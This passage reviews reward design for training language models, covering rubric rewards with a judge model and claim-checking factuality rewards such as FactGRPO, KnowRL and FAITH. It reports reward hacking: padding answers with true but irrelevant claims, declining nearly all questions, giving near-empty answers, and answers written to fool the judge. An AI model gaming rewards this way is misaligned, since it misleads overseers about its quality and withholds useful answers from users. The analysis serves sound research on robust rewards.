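Even a reward model that detects an error may offset it with credit for the response's other strengths. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, designed a reward that prevents this when training models to answer questions about images. Each question has a list of criteria, some essential and some additional. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, gets zero reward, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer to the main question.

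For criteria with a definite answer, such as a number or a name, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program checks it. The model does not see the correct value during extraction, so it cannot copy that value. The same model judges the remaining criteria by comparing the response with a written reference. It never gets the image, because it might work out the answer itself and give the response credit for it.

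Yu and colleagues trained this judge on ordinary sampled answers, using the median verdict of several stronger models as the label. The share of criteria it judged correctly rose from 71.7% to 95.0%. It judged every criterion correctly for 87.3% of the answers, so it made at least one mistake on about one answer in eight. With a rule this strict, a single mistake by the judge on an essential criterion can eliminate the reward for a good answer.

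The researchers used deliberately faulty answers only to test the judge. They had 250 of each kind and measured how often a criterion received credit that it did not deserve:

| Faulty answer | Full method | Without the program | With the correct values visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Off-topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
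| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% | 22.4% |

The wrong but plausible answers are most similar to responses with inserted errors, though the editing model rewrote the whole response. Among these answers, undeserved credit was less common for criteria that the program checked (3.2%) than for those that the judge assessed (8.7%). The test did not include the judge before training, so it shows how well the final system works but not how much training improved it.

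One example shows why a fixed check can help. The question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. A long response described a "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. The judge gave it full credit because the description fitted. When the model instead had to extract the name, it found none, and the program gave no credit.

Models trained with this reward averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 tests, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for models rewarded only for the final answer. The comparison tests the whole method, so it does not show whether the rule about essential criteria caused the difference.

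### Rewards that check each claim

A reward can also count errors directly. A language model splits an answer into claims, a search looks for evidence on each, and the reward depends on how many claims the evidence supports. One such method, FactGRPO, comes from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, the main part of its reward is

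$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

Two further terms can reward detail and relevance, but the released settings give detail a weight of zero.

If an answer makes ten claims and all are true, the main term of its reward is 10/11, or 0.91. If one of the ten is false, the term falls to 9/11, or 0.82. But adding a true claim always raises the term, even if the claim is irrelevant to the question. After eleven such additions, the answer with the error has 20 true claims out of 21, and its main term is 20/22, the same as for the answer with no errors.

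In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found that the average value of this reward in long biographies rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. This is a correlation across answers that could also differ in other ways, but under the formula, padding would raise the main term even if nothing else changed. The relevance term was too weak to prevent this.

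The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this much. About 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for the methods that produce long answers. It also made slightly fewer claims than the untrained model. The researchers trained it for only about a tenth of the original number of steps, so longer training could have increased padding.

Other rewards had different weaknesses. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $3p - 1$ on average, which is more than the 1 point for declining only when $p$ is above two-thirds. In four training runs that departed from the published recipe, the model ended up declining 97% to 100% of questions. KnowRL's own released model declined 93% of 500 short questions. Its accuracy on the questions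 it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

A third method, FAITH, produced answers only a few words long. Its biographies had the highest share of supported claims of the five methods, but they contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. A model can lower its error rate by saying almost nothing or by adding true claims that are easy to get right.

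Amatya and colleagues trained all five methods on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None substantially improved on the untrained model overall. FactGRPO had a small but statistically significant gain on biographies after the researchers excluded irrelevant claims, but it lost 18 points on a test of common misconceptions. These results show that counting errors is not enough to make a reward reliable. They don't refute the original claims for each method, because the researchers used smaller training budgets and ran each method only once.

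The count can also be wrong. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many of the apparent errors were therefore true statements for which the search had not found evidence. A reward based on this checker would penalize some correct but obscure facts.

### Learning the error or the marks of editing

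A reward model trained on inserted errors might learn to recognize signs of editing instead of the errors themselves. If one language model writes all the faulty versions, the reward model could identify them by their phrasing without checking any facts.

CROME makes this shortcut harder because its rewrites improve some answers and degrade others, so a reward model cannot identify the better version from signs of rewriting alone. The tie pairs also put some rewritten answers under unrelated questions, where penalizing every edited text would be wrong. The version without ties scores lower, which is consistent with this explanation. Some shortcuts remain possible, because degrading and improving a text may leave different traces.

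CROME's gains on RewardBench and reWordBench, which did not use Gemini's rewrites, show that it learned more than the patterns in Gemini's edits. But neither benchmark measures natural factual errors separately. The factuality set of RewardBench 2, which contains natural errors, would be a better test.

The evidence from process reward models is mixed. GPRM, which was trained partly on inserted errors, did well on the natural errors in ProcessBench, so a model trained this way can still do well on natural errors. However, its written analyses and other training data could also explain its score. PathFinder-PRM was not trained on inserted errors, yet it beat the Qwen model on PRMBench, where errors are inserted, and lost to it on ProcessBench. Results on inserted and natural errors can therefore differ even when a model has not learned to recognize marks left by editing.

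The most direct comparisons involve error detectors that are not reward models. The detectors that Chang and colleagues trained on synthetic errors found natural unsupported claims almost as well as synthetic ones, while the Sudoku models that Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained on inserted errors missed most natural errors. This may be because the detectors could compare each summary with its sources, while the Sudoku models had to find mistakes in their own reasoning. That explanation is tentative, since there are only two studies and their tasks are very different, but it suggests that training on inserted errors carries over best when the reward model can check an answer against independent evidence.
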